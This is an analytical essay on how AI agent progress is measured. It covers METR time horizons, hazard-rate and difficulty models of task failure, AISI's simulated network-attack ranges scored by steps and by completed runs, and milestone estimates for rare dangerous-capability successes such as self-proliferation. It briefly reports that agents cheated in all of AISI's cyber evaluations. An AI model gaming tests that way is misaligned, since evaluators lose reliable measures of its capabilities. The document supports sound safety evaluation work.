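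However, there may be another flat stretch beyond the longest tasks in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relation between human time and difficulty could become flatter or steeper past 30 hours. Cotra gives a reason to expect it to flatten. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but people routinely split a month-long software project among several workers. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, they might manage much larger projects by dividing them up, and a modest improvement could then take the measured horizon from weeks to years. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a long project cleanly is itself hard.

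How well human time predicts AI success also varies between fields. Nguyen and Fithian report that earlier studies found it a poor predictor on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A horizon in hours means much less for those tasks, even with a carefully fitted curve.

### What holds for the trend

ErnestScribbler's analysis found that doubling times are more robust than single horizons. This is partly because if every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is also twice as long, and the time between doublings doesn't change.

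Errors in estimated task length that grow with the length of the task have little effect on the doubling time over the whole range. Kwa puts that range at roughly a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the lengths of the longest tasks are overestimated by a factor of two relative to the shortest, and the error grows evenly in between, the true range is about 12 doublings and the true doubling time is about 8% longer. The same error matters more over a short period. A rise from two hours to 12 is 2.6 doublings, but if the 12-hour tasks really take six hours, it is only 1.6.

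The shape of the trend is less certain than its average pace. In a February 2026 reanalysis cited by Nguyen and Fithian, Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's newer data: an exponential, two that could grow faster than an exponential, and one that levelled off. All four fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR's earlier comparison favoured an exponential, but it covered a longer period and tested different alternatives.

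METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing. But it also explains that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different predictions of where growth will stop. Forecasts are also sensitive to assumptions about acceleration. In one model that Kwa describes, changing only how quickly growth accelerates moves the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

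Doubling times also depend on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human participants, whose success rate falls as tasks get longer. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The gap is large, but it doesn't require any extra progress. If the success rates of people and models both follow METR's curve, with slopes b and β, the two curves cross at a length t where

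log t = (β log h − b log h′)/(β − b).

Here h is the model's 50% horizon and h′ is the human one. If h′ and the slopes (β for the model, b for humans) stay fixed, the crossing point doubles β/(β − b) times as fast as h. If human success falls 72% as steeply as the model's, this factor is about 3.6, which shortens a doubling time of 6.8 months to 1.9 months. The new measure is useful for estimating when models become more reliable than people, but its doubling time isn't a correction to METR's.

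There is still good evidence that time horizons on software tasks like METR's have grown exponentially since 2019. Growth has probably been faster since 2023, but the exact pace depends on the task suite. A large difference in horizon between two models usually shows which is better, but little can be concluded from a small one. Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

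A single leap can still change a forecast a lot. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. After Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours, also citing other evidence of rapid progress. The November report on METR's new suite put recent models at about one work week, or 40 hours. The suites differ, so the comparison is loose, but this is closer to the upper figure from January than to the later forecast of more than 100.

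## What falling success on longer tasks says about failure within a task

METR's curve compares different tasks, and agents pass most of the short ones and fewer of the long ones. This may be because each extra step in a run is another chance to fail, so the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of passing each step, as in the 20-step task. If so, pass/fail scores on real tasks magnify small gains in the way pⁿ predicts. But the curve could also fall for other reasons.

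### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version of this reading. An agent has the same hazard rate, or chance of failing next, for every minute of work a task would take a person. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element, except that human working time takes the place of clock time.

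Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, as it does in a chain of equal steps. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice and pass a two-day task.

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which is also the ratio with equal steps. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

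The formula is pⁿ with n counted in human minutes instead of steps, so there is no need to decide how large a step is. Under this formula, the chance of completing a 60-minute task is the same as the chance of completing six 10-minute tasks in a row, or sixty one-minute tasks in a row.

Ord fitted these exponential curves to METR's results for six agents. They matched the results about as well overall as METR's own curves did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord made this comparison by eye, however, and called for a formal test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, whereas an exponential curve predicts 0.32. Ord attributed the difference to noise, but the ratios that Kwa and colleagues reported for other models also tended to be below 0.32.

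The 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace. Ord also argued that a constant hazard rate explains this, but METR's curve produces the same pattern whenever its slope stays fixed, so the matching pace isn't evidence for a constant rate.

A constant failure rate fitted the results for people less well. METR's human participants succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the graph might combine people of different ability.

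### Why Ord gave up the constant rate

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long machines last:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape κ sets how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate stays constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's estimates of κ as about 0.37 for humans and 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models.

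The shape makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon. The table shows the predicted success rates of three workers with the same two-hour horizon.

| Task length | κ = 1 (constant hazard) | κ = 0.6 (agents) | κ = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) withdrew the hypothesis that the hazard rate is constant. Ord was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model, meaning that the hazard rate fell as a task went on. A better fit alone wouldn't have been decisive, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Ord also noted that κ had stayed near 0.6 as models improved, so progress had come from a lower hazard rate throughout the task.

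Hamilton's fit didn't settle which curve to use. METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

In his withdrawal, Ord assumes that the shape of METR's curve shows how the hazard changes during a task. Zhao argues that the shape can't show this, because the runs at each length come from different tasks.

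Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task.

| Task length | Pass rate, easy tasks | Pass rate, hard tasks | Average pass rate | Two runs both pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 36% |
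| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% | 13% |

Within each task, the agent's chance of failing in the next hour stays constant. The average pass rate alone makes this hazard appear to fall steeply, from 42% in the first hour to 23% in the second and about 8% per hour between the fourth and the eighth. The average falls more slowly at long lengths because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks, and almost every remaining success comes from an easy one.

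Demographers have known about this effect for decades. Death rates in a population can fall with age simply because the frailest people die first. Ord had warned in a 2025 footnote that tasks with different constant hazards would together appear to have a declining hazard.

Zhao shows that any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, and any METR curve with a slope β of 1 or less, can come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards. These curves can also come from tasks whose hazards rise, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. If every task's hazard has the same Weibull shape and differs only in level, a fitted κ of 0.6 shows only that κ within each task is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and widely varying difficulty, the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than most of the estimates that had changed Ord's mind.

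Real tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Moss's February 2026 reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, modeled a task's difficulty as depending partly on how long it takes a human and partly on chance. It estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% chance of passing a 21-minute task of average difficulty for its length. For a task picked at random from those of the same length, the chance was 80% only if the tasks were 0.8 minutes long, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it.

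Kwa and Barry replied that METR's method pools all tasks of a given length, so its horizons are closer to those for a randomly picked task. Moss then dropped the claim that METR's horizons describe a task of average difficulty. Barry also suspected that Moss had overestimated the spread by including tasks whose human times are only estimates. The size of the spread is therefore uncertain, but any spread makes the average curve shallower than a typical task's curve.

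### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs provide information that the average curve lacks. If an agent passes half of all two-hour tasks, it might have a 50% chance of passing each one, or it might always pass half of them and always fail the rest. Both cases give the same 50% horizon, but the average chance that two runs of the same task both pass, called pass^2, is 25% in the first case and 50% in the second.

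Zhao shows how pass^2 can also reveal whether the hazard rises or falls. Let w be the shape of the hazard within a task, with w = 1 for a constant hazard, and let Z be the difficulty of a particular task. A run succeeds with probability

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^w).

Two independent runs of a task both succeed with probability p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^w). A single run of an equally difficult task 2^(1/w) times as long has the same probability of success. Averaged over all tasks, pass^2 at one length therefore equals the ordinary pass rate at 2^(1/w) times that length.

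With a constant hazard (w = 1), this factor is two. In the table of easy and hard tasks, two runs of a one-hour task both pass 45% of the time, the same as the average pass rate on two-hour tasks. Each value in the last column matches the average in the next row, which shows that the hazards within tasks are constant. The factor would be only 1.4 if w were 2, and 3.2 if w were 0.6.

Runs of the same task agree more when the hazard rises because a steeply rising hazard acts almost like a cutoff. The agent nearly always passes if the task ends before the hazard becomes high, and nearly always fails if the task continues past that point. Tasks of the same length can have different cutoffs, but runs of any one task mostly end the same way.

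Repeated runs of the same agent on the same METR task often have the same result. GPT-5 always passed a third of METR's two-hour tasks, always failed a third and had mixed results on the rest. With even odds on every task, six runs would all agree on only about one task in 32. If GPT-5 had even odds on the mixed third, two runs on the same task would both pass about 42% of the time. On the curve Zhao fitted to GPT-5's original results, the ordinary pass rate falls to 42% on tasks about 1.35 times as long as its horizon. If hazards were constant, it would fall that far only on tasks twice as long as the horizon, though the calculation is rough because the tasks ranged from 90 minutes to three hours.

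The same pattern appears across models. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of model-task pairs, the runs either all passed or all failed. If runs were independent and a task's length determined its pass rate, the figure would have been only about 60%.

If hazards are constant, passing four runs in a row is as hard as passing one run of a task four times as long, so the 50% horizon for passing all four should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites a 2026 analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found the ordinary horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the four-run horizon, averaged over the models in each of METR's two data releases.

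### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao estimated 1/w for each model from these releases, which cover the original and enlarged suites. The value is 1 if the hazard is constant, above 1 if it falls and below 1 if it rises.

For the five strongest models in the original release, the estimates ranged from 0.24 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 0.45 for Claude Opus 4.5, with all five 95% confidence intervals entirely below 1. Succeeding twice at a task was only as hard as succeeding once at a task 18% to 36% longer, rather than one twice as long. In the main analysis of the newer release, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 1.

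No model in either release had an interval entirely above 1 in any of the analyses Zhao counts as evidence, so the data don't support Ord's revised view that hazards decline during a task. They don't rule it out for every model, since many of the intervals include 1.

The evidence for a rising hazard depends on several assumptions, including that runs of the same task are independent. If a server fault or software bug makes several runs fail together, their results agree for a reason unrelated to the task. To reduce this risk, Zhao also ran the comparison using only runs that METR had started in different batches. All five intervals in the original release stayed below 1. In the newer release, only five of the strongest models had enough data for this test, and three of them passed.

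That check can't remove the effect of a cause shared by all batches. Such a cause would have to produce a correlation of 0.57 to 0.77 between runs to make the results of the original release's strongest models consistent with a constant hazard. That correlation would be high, but Zhao's test for correlation within batches was too imprecise to rule it out for those models.

Zhao also assumes that tasks of different lengths have the same spread of difficulty, which is doubtful for a suite assembled from several sources. Dropping all the very short single-step tasks did not change the number of intervals below 1 in either release. Zhao further assumes that the average success rate follows METR's curve, and that METR's choice of which tasks to run more often was unrelated to their difficulty.

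The human times are a bigger problem. In the newer release, none of the ten strongest models had an interval below 1 when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed, and none of the six models that Zhao could test on tasks with estimated times alone had one either. Each subset has fewer tasks, which widens the intervals, but the estimates also moved towards 1. The median estimate across all the models Zhao could test was 0.66 on all tasks, 0.78 on timed tasks and 0.98 on tasks with estimated times. Zhao hasn't identified the cause. Purely random errors in the human times would instead lower the estimates and hide a rising hazard.

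Even if all these assumptions hold, w describes the shape of the hazard within a task only if a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a four-hour task. METR's data can't be used to test this because they don't include the same task at two lengths.

### Human minutes are not steps

Difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time people need for a task. If so, an estimate of w above 1 may be no evidence of what happens late in a run. Several results show that human time and difficulty can be only loosely related.

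*Beyond pass@1* grouped 396 tasks into four ranges by how long they take people, had ten open models attempt each task three times, and concluded that success falls faster than it would if steps failed independently. Qwen3 30B passed 76% of tasks of up to five minutes. The paper assumed that tasks of 30 minutes to two hours have about four times as many steps, which predicts a pass rate of 0.76⁴, or 33%. The actual rate was 22%. But those tasks take people at least six times as long, and a constant risk of failure per minute of human time predicts a pass rate of at most 19%. Whether success fell faster than expected therefore depends on whether task length is measured in assumed steps or in minutes.

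DeepSeek V3's success rate falls much less as tasks get longer. It passed 93% of tasks of up to five minutes and 80% of tasks of two hours or more. If its chance of failing were constant per minute, it would pass at most 17% of the longer tasks. The paper attributes the steep falls in other models' success rates to clustered errors, but at a given error rate, clustering would raise the share of tasks completed.

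Average partial scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest range to 0.44 in the longest, but on document tasks they barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person just as long.

Task length can fail to predict success even within software work. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a task's monetary value and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark. The value should roughly track the hours an engineer would need, and METR's staff don't know why there was no correlation.

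With a constant hazard per minute, an agent that passes 95% of two-minute tasks should pass only 46% of 30-minute ones. That is hard to reconcile with METR's own suite, where difficulty stays flat between two and 30 minutes.

### When the hardest part decides

METR's curve can also arise without a risk of failure that accumulates over the task. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the strength of a chess opponent. A longer task is more likely to contain something very hard, and Hilton's model assumes that success depends only on the hardest part.

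In the model, a task draws a number of random values proportional to its length, and an agent draws a number of values that represents its ability. The agent passes if its highest value is greater than the task's highest value. If the agent draws a values and the task draws b, each of the a + b values is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent passes with probability

a/(a + b).

An agent that draws 120 values has a 50% chance of succeeding on a task that draws 120 values and a 67% chance on one that draws 60. These probabilities follow METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1.

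Hilton compared this prediction with METR's original results. The slopes for 14 agents ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and most were a little below 1, as would be expected if the human times contained errors. The slope for humans was 0.56. Newer agents fit the prediction less well. In Zhao's estimates for the enlarged suite, the slope for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 0.61, though a few failures on very short tasks can flatten that curve considerably.

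Hilton's model also has to be consistent with how often repeated runs of the same task agree. If the task and the agent both get new random values in every run, two runs at the 50% horizon both pass only 25% of the time. If the task's values stay fixed and only the agent's change, the rate rises to 33%, still below the roughly 42% estimated for GPT-5. The agent's strength on a particular task must therefore be partly fixed too, which is plausible if the agent either knows how to do the hardest part or doesn't.

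Ord replied that a more natural model would have the agent face a series of challenges of varying difficulty, with its chance of completing the task equal to the product of its chances on each. This becomes the constant-hazard model if all the chances are equal, but if one is much lower than the rest, success depends mostly on the hardest challenge, as in Hilton's model. Hilton agreed that longer tasks probably have both more parts and harder ones, but thought the data were too noisy to fit a model with both.

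Another explanation also multiplies probabilities across subtasks, but it doesn't assume that agents fail at random. Suppose tasks draw their subtasks from a large pool, and an agent can't do 2% of the subtasks in it. The agent can do a task with n subtasks with probability 0.98ⁿ, so it passes about half of all tasks with 34 subtasks. Its success rate falls exponentially with length, as it would with a constant hazard rate, but the apparent hazard rate is the share of subtasks the agent hasn't learned, and repeated runs of any one task always end the same way.

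In this pure form, pass^2 would equal the ordinary pass rate and Zhao's 1/w would be 0. Measured values of 1/w are above 0, but for the strongest models in the original release they are closer to 0 than to 1. Adding subtasks that the agent completes only some of the time would explain the third of tasks on which GPT-5 had mixed results. Strong agreement between runs therefore supports fixed gaps in ability as much as it supports a hazard that rises during a run.

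### What would settle the question

Time-horizon data are consistent with the view that completing a task requires succeeding at many subtasks, but they don't favour that view over the alternatives. A constant hazard, a rising hazard, a single hardest part and a fixed set of missing skills can all produce a similar decline in success as tasks get longer. The pass/fail results also don't show where an agent went wrong, or whether it had recovered from earlier mistakes.

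They do suggest how much more abruptly the result on a single task can change than the average pass rate. With a slope of 1, the horizon must double about six times for the average pass rate on tasks of one length to rise from 10% to 90%. Under Zhao's model, with the estimates for the strongest models in the original release, the pass rate on a single task rises that much in only one or two doublings, if better agents differ only in the scale of their curves. The result on a single task can therefore jump whether or not the task is a chain of many steps.

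Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on shortened versions of the same task to find out what happens within it. Researchers could take a long software project and define what a correct result looks like after one, two and four hours of human work. If an agent completes the one-hour version 80% of the time, its expected success rate on the four-hour version is 41% if the hazard is constant, 60% if it falls with a shape of 0.6, and 3% if it rises with a shape of 2. Fifty runs at each length would be enough to distinguish these cases on a single project, and repeating the test on many projects would show how much tasks differ.

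A falling success rate could still mean that the later work is harder, so researchers should start some runs in the middle, with the earlier work already done correctly. If agents that start there do as well on the later work as agents that did the earlier work themselves, the length of the run alone isn't causing failures. Researchers could also insert a mistake into the earlier work, as Zhao suggests, and see how often agents repair it. Serval did this with a simple counting task, but no comparable test exists for the long software tasks behind METR's horizon.

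## A simulated network attack scored by steps and by completed runs

A pass/fail result doesn't show how far an agent got before it failed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into and take over. AISI counts how many steps of the attack each run completes and how many runs reach the end. Both scores come from the same runs, so any difference between them comes from the scoring.

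The Last Ones, the range with the most published results, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines and four subnetworks. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete the steps in order, from first exploration to full control, so the steps are milestones.

The Last Ones is easier than many real targets. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and actions that would set off alarms carry no penalty. The designers also built an attack route into it. AISI therefore concludes only that a model completing the attack can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access.

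Each run has a token budget, which caps how much text the model can process. AISI mostly reports results at 10 million and 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85.

### Steps and completions side by side

The averages below, at 10 million tokens, come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The completed runs are at 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, which AISI ran only up to 10 million.

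| Model | Date | Average steps, 10M tokens | Average steps, 100M tokens | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | – | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | about 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 9.8 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | – | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | April 2026 | – | – | 6 of 10 |
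| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | – | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | – | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | – | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best |

Mythos Preview has two rows because AISI tested two versions of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the result for the first version, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results for a newer version and for GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the first version was internal, and Anthropic gave the newer, stronger one to its partners on 7 April.

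GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their averages and the last row come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. The figure for Opus 4.5 is approximate because it relies on AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5.

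### The warning in the step score

Until April 2026, every model AISI had tested on The Last Ones had a completion rate of zero, so only the step score could distinguish GPT-4o from Opus 4.6. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose almost sixfold in 18 months, and at 100 million tokens Opus 4.6 completed about half the steps on average. The best single run of that period completed 22 steps. These step scores gave good reason to expect completed runs before long.

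It was harder to say how soon. If a run had the same chance of ending at each of the 32 steps, an average of 16 steps would correspond to a completion rate of about 22%. The averages for Mythos Preview's early version, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 would correspond to rates of about 46%, 25% and 8%. At these rates, the four models together would be expected to complete about ten of their 40 runs, but they completed four. With so few runs, chance could explain part of this gap. Harder steps late in the range would also produce it.

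The averages also don't show how much the runs differed. Three of the early Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the six-step gain between the two models therefore came from the three runs that got past the point where the others stopped and then finished the attack. Kimi K3's runs were similarly divided, with one completed run and an average of about 15 steps in the other nine.

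This pattern could arise because a few steps in the middle of the attack are hard, or because some runs go well from the start and others go badly. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It warns that a model may stall like this because it lacks the skill for one particular step or because it can't keep planning and working over a long attack. Step counts show where an agent stopped, but someone has to read the transcripts to find out why.

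Neither score is safe from cheating, either. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### How abrupt the rise was

In May 2026 AISI wrote that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its earlier trends in time horizons, which it calculates from pass/fail results on a separate set of shorter cyber tasks. The step score on The Last Ones provides a partly independent check of that finding.

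From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the average at 100 million tokens rose by about five steps in two and a half months. From Opus 4.6 to the early Mythos Preview, it rose by six steps in two months, which is only slightly faster. Over those same two months, the completion rate rose from 0% to 30%, which looks much more dramatic.

The later version of Mythos Preview probably broke the trend. If its four failed runs got as far as the early version's failed runs, it averaged about 26 steps, ten more than Opus 4.6. That would be twice the previous gain, in less time. The step score probably jumped too, though less sharply than the completion rate, which reached 60%.

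Ten runs per model are too few to measure any of these differences very precisely. If two equally good agents had ten runs each and three of the 20 succeeded, all three successes would come from the same agent about one time in five. The difference between zero completed runs for Opus 4.6 and three for Mythos Preview is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of a large improvement. The step averages are also imprecise. The early Mythos Preview's runs varied so much that its average of 22 steps has a standard error of at least two steps.

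Pooling many tests gives better evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The later Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The early Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, which is consistent with their equal completion rates on The Last Ones.

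Epoch's index mixes pass/fail scores with partial credit. It scores AISI's ranges by the average share of steps completed, and another benchmark, ExploitBench, by the share of 16 capabilities that an agent reaches with a known software flaw. Both were among the tests with the biggest jumps, so pass/fail scoring can't account for the whole leap. However, Epoch's conclusion is mostly about exploiting known flaws, and Epoch is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones.

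### Six more steps from a larger budget

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. The larger budget added about as many steps as switching from Opus 4.6 to the early Mythos Preview. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the tenfold increase raised scores by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and that using the extra tokens took no particular technical skill.

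The token budget matters even more for completion. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions for any model, including Mythos Preview, and might have seen a sudden jump in completions after raising the limit.

Low token limits affect long tasks most. On AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of the tasks. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so equal gains require ever larger increases in tokens.

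Older models gain less from a larger token budget. The Decoder describes AISI's chart of steps against tokens, on which GPT-4o's line flattens early while the newest models' lines climb steeply after the first million tokens. Because the gap between old and new models widens as the budget grows, two testers with different budgets could measure different rates of progress from the same models.

### Cyber time horizons

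The same problem affects AISI's doubling times. AISI estimates them from its narrow suite, a set of self-contained tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one system. It has timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It calculates each model's 80% time horizon with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

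In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Leaving out any one model kept the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons on software tasks over the same period.

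Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI left open whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. The suite offered little evidence either way because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Mythos Preview passed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 passed five every time. As with METR's suite, there were too few failures to show where success drops off, so the upper ends of the error bars were very high.

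The token limit adds to the uncertainty. For models released over the year before its later analysis, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If the February trend steepened by the same proportion, the horizon would double about every three months, though the two figures cover different periods. The higher limit also raised the best horizon from about two hours to about 14. The 14-hour estimate depends heavily on the fitted curve because it is longer than any task AISI listed in May.

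A token cap is still useful for comparing models over time. AISI kept the small cap partly because success rates without a cap were too high for it to calculate a horizon. But a doubling time measured under a fixed cap describes how quickly agents improve within that cap, which may be slower than their progress with as many tokens as they can use.

### Late steps take longer

The step score counts all 32 steps equally, though some would take a person much longer than others. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that an expert would need about 6 hours for the 22 steps completed in the best run at the time, and 14 hours for the whole range. That run completed 69% of the steps but only 43% of the work, measured in expert time. On these figures, an expert would average 16 minutes per step on the first 22 steps and 48 minutes per step on the last ten.

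Average step counts therefore make agents look closer to finishing than they are. Opus 4.6's 16 steps are half of the steps in the range, but at 16 minutes each, they would take an expert a little over four hours, less than a third of the time needed for the whole range.

AISI has published two estimates of that total. Its paper on models up to February 2026 gives 14 hours, and its posts from April to July 2026 give 20 hours for the same 32 steps. The posts give only a total, so the 6 hours for the best run belong to the older estimate and can't simply be divided by 20.

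The revision doesn't change the conclusion, as long as AISI didn't shorten its estimate for any step. The first 22 steps make up 30% of the work if all six extra hours went to the last ten steps, and 60% if they all went to the first 22. Both figures are smaller than the first 22 steps' 69% share of the step count.

Weighting each step by the time it takes a human would make the score a better measure of how much work an agent has saved, but not necessarily of how close the agent is to finishing. Human time only loosely predicts how difficult a step is for an agent.

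### Seven steps leave little to see

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps. The newest models in the paper averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and none completed more than three, but they were the first to complete any steps reliably. The early version of Mythos Preview also failed to finish. The later version was the first model to complete the range, doing so in three of ten runs.

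The step score gave very little warning here. Runs averaged 1.4 steps, so most ended after the first or second, and each further step adds 14 percentage points. An agent could get much better at the third step, but its score wouldn't rise until it completed that step. A similar improvement has more chances to raise the score on a task with 32 steps.

If a model gets stuck on an early step, the run doesn't test the skills needed for later ones. AISI explains that the early Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer-network part of Cooling Tower, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. AISI could measure that ability separately by starting some runs after the point where the model got stuck.

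The completion score is more informative than the step score for the later version. Epoch AI had to leave the three completed runs out of its index because the index uses average steps and AISI reported only the number of completions.

### From no completed runs to all of them

By July 2026, The Last Ones was also becoming too easy to separate the best models, since an average of 28.5 steps leaves little room for improvement. AISI had already begun building harder ranges. On 1 December it published results for Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately build in an attack path.

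GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

This jump is too large to be a small improvement magnified by pass/fail scoring. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol's true completion rate was as high as 20% and GPT-6.2 Astra's was as low as 80%, the risk of failing each step in a chain of equal, independent steps would have to fall about sevenfold, almost regardless of the number of steps. The risk could have fallen gradually, through models released in between, or all at once.

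Some of the gain may come from the test conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and that no security team was watching the network. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit the model's help with cyberattacks. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

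Scoring by steps is also harder on a network like Zero Energy, where two agents may break in by different routes. A checklist based on one route would give too little credit to an agent that took the other. On The Last Ones, AISI could list the steps in advance because it had planted the route.

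## Using milestones to estimate successes too rare to observe

Step counts on The Last Ones suggested that agents would eventually complete the task, but they didn't give the probability that a run would succeed. Safety evaluators sometimes need that probability. Suppose a model has failed a dangerous task in all 20 test runs. If its true success rate is 1%, someone who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. If the rate is 0.0001%, the chance of any success in 1,000 tries is about 0.1%. Twenty straight failures would be unsurprising at either rate.

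Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed methods for estimating such small rates in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They applied the methods to self-proliferation tasks, which test whether an agent could, for example, set up its own infrastructure or acquire resources.

### Multiplying the milestones

The simplest estimate of an agent's success rate is the share of complete runs that succeed. Phuong and colleagues call this the end-to-end method. The estimate is right on average, but when the success rate is p, a tester needs an average of 1/p runs to see one success.

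The milestone method calculates the chance of completing the task as a product:

P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₂) × …

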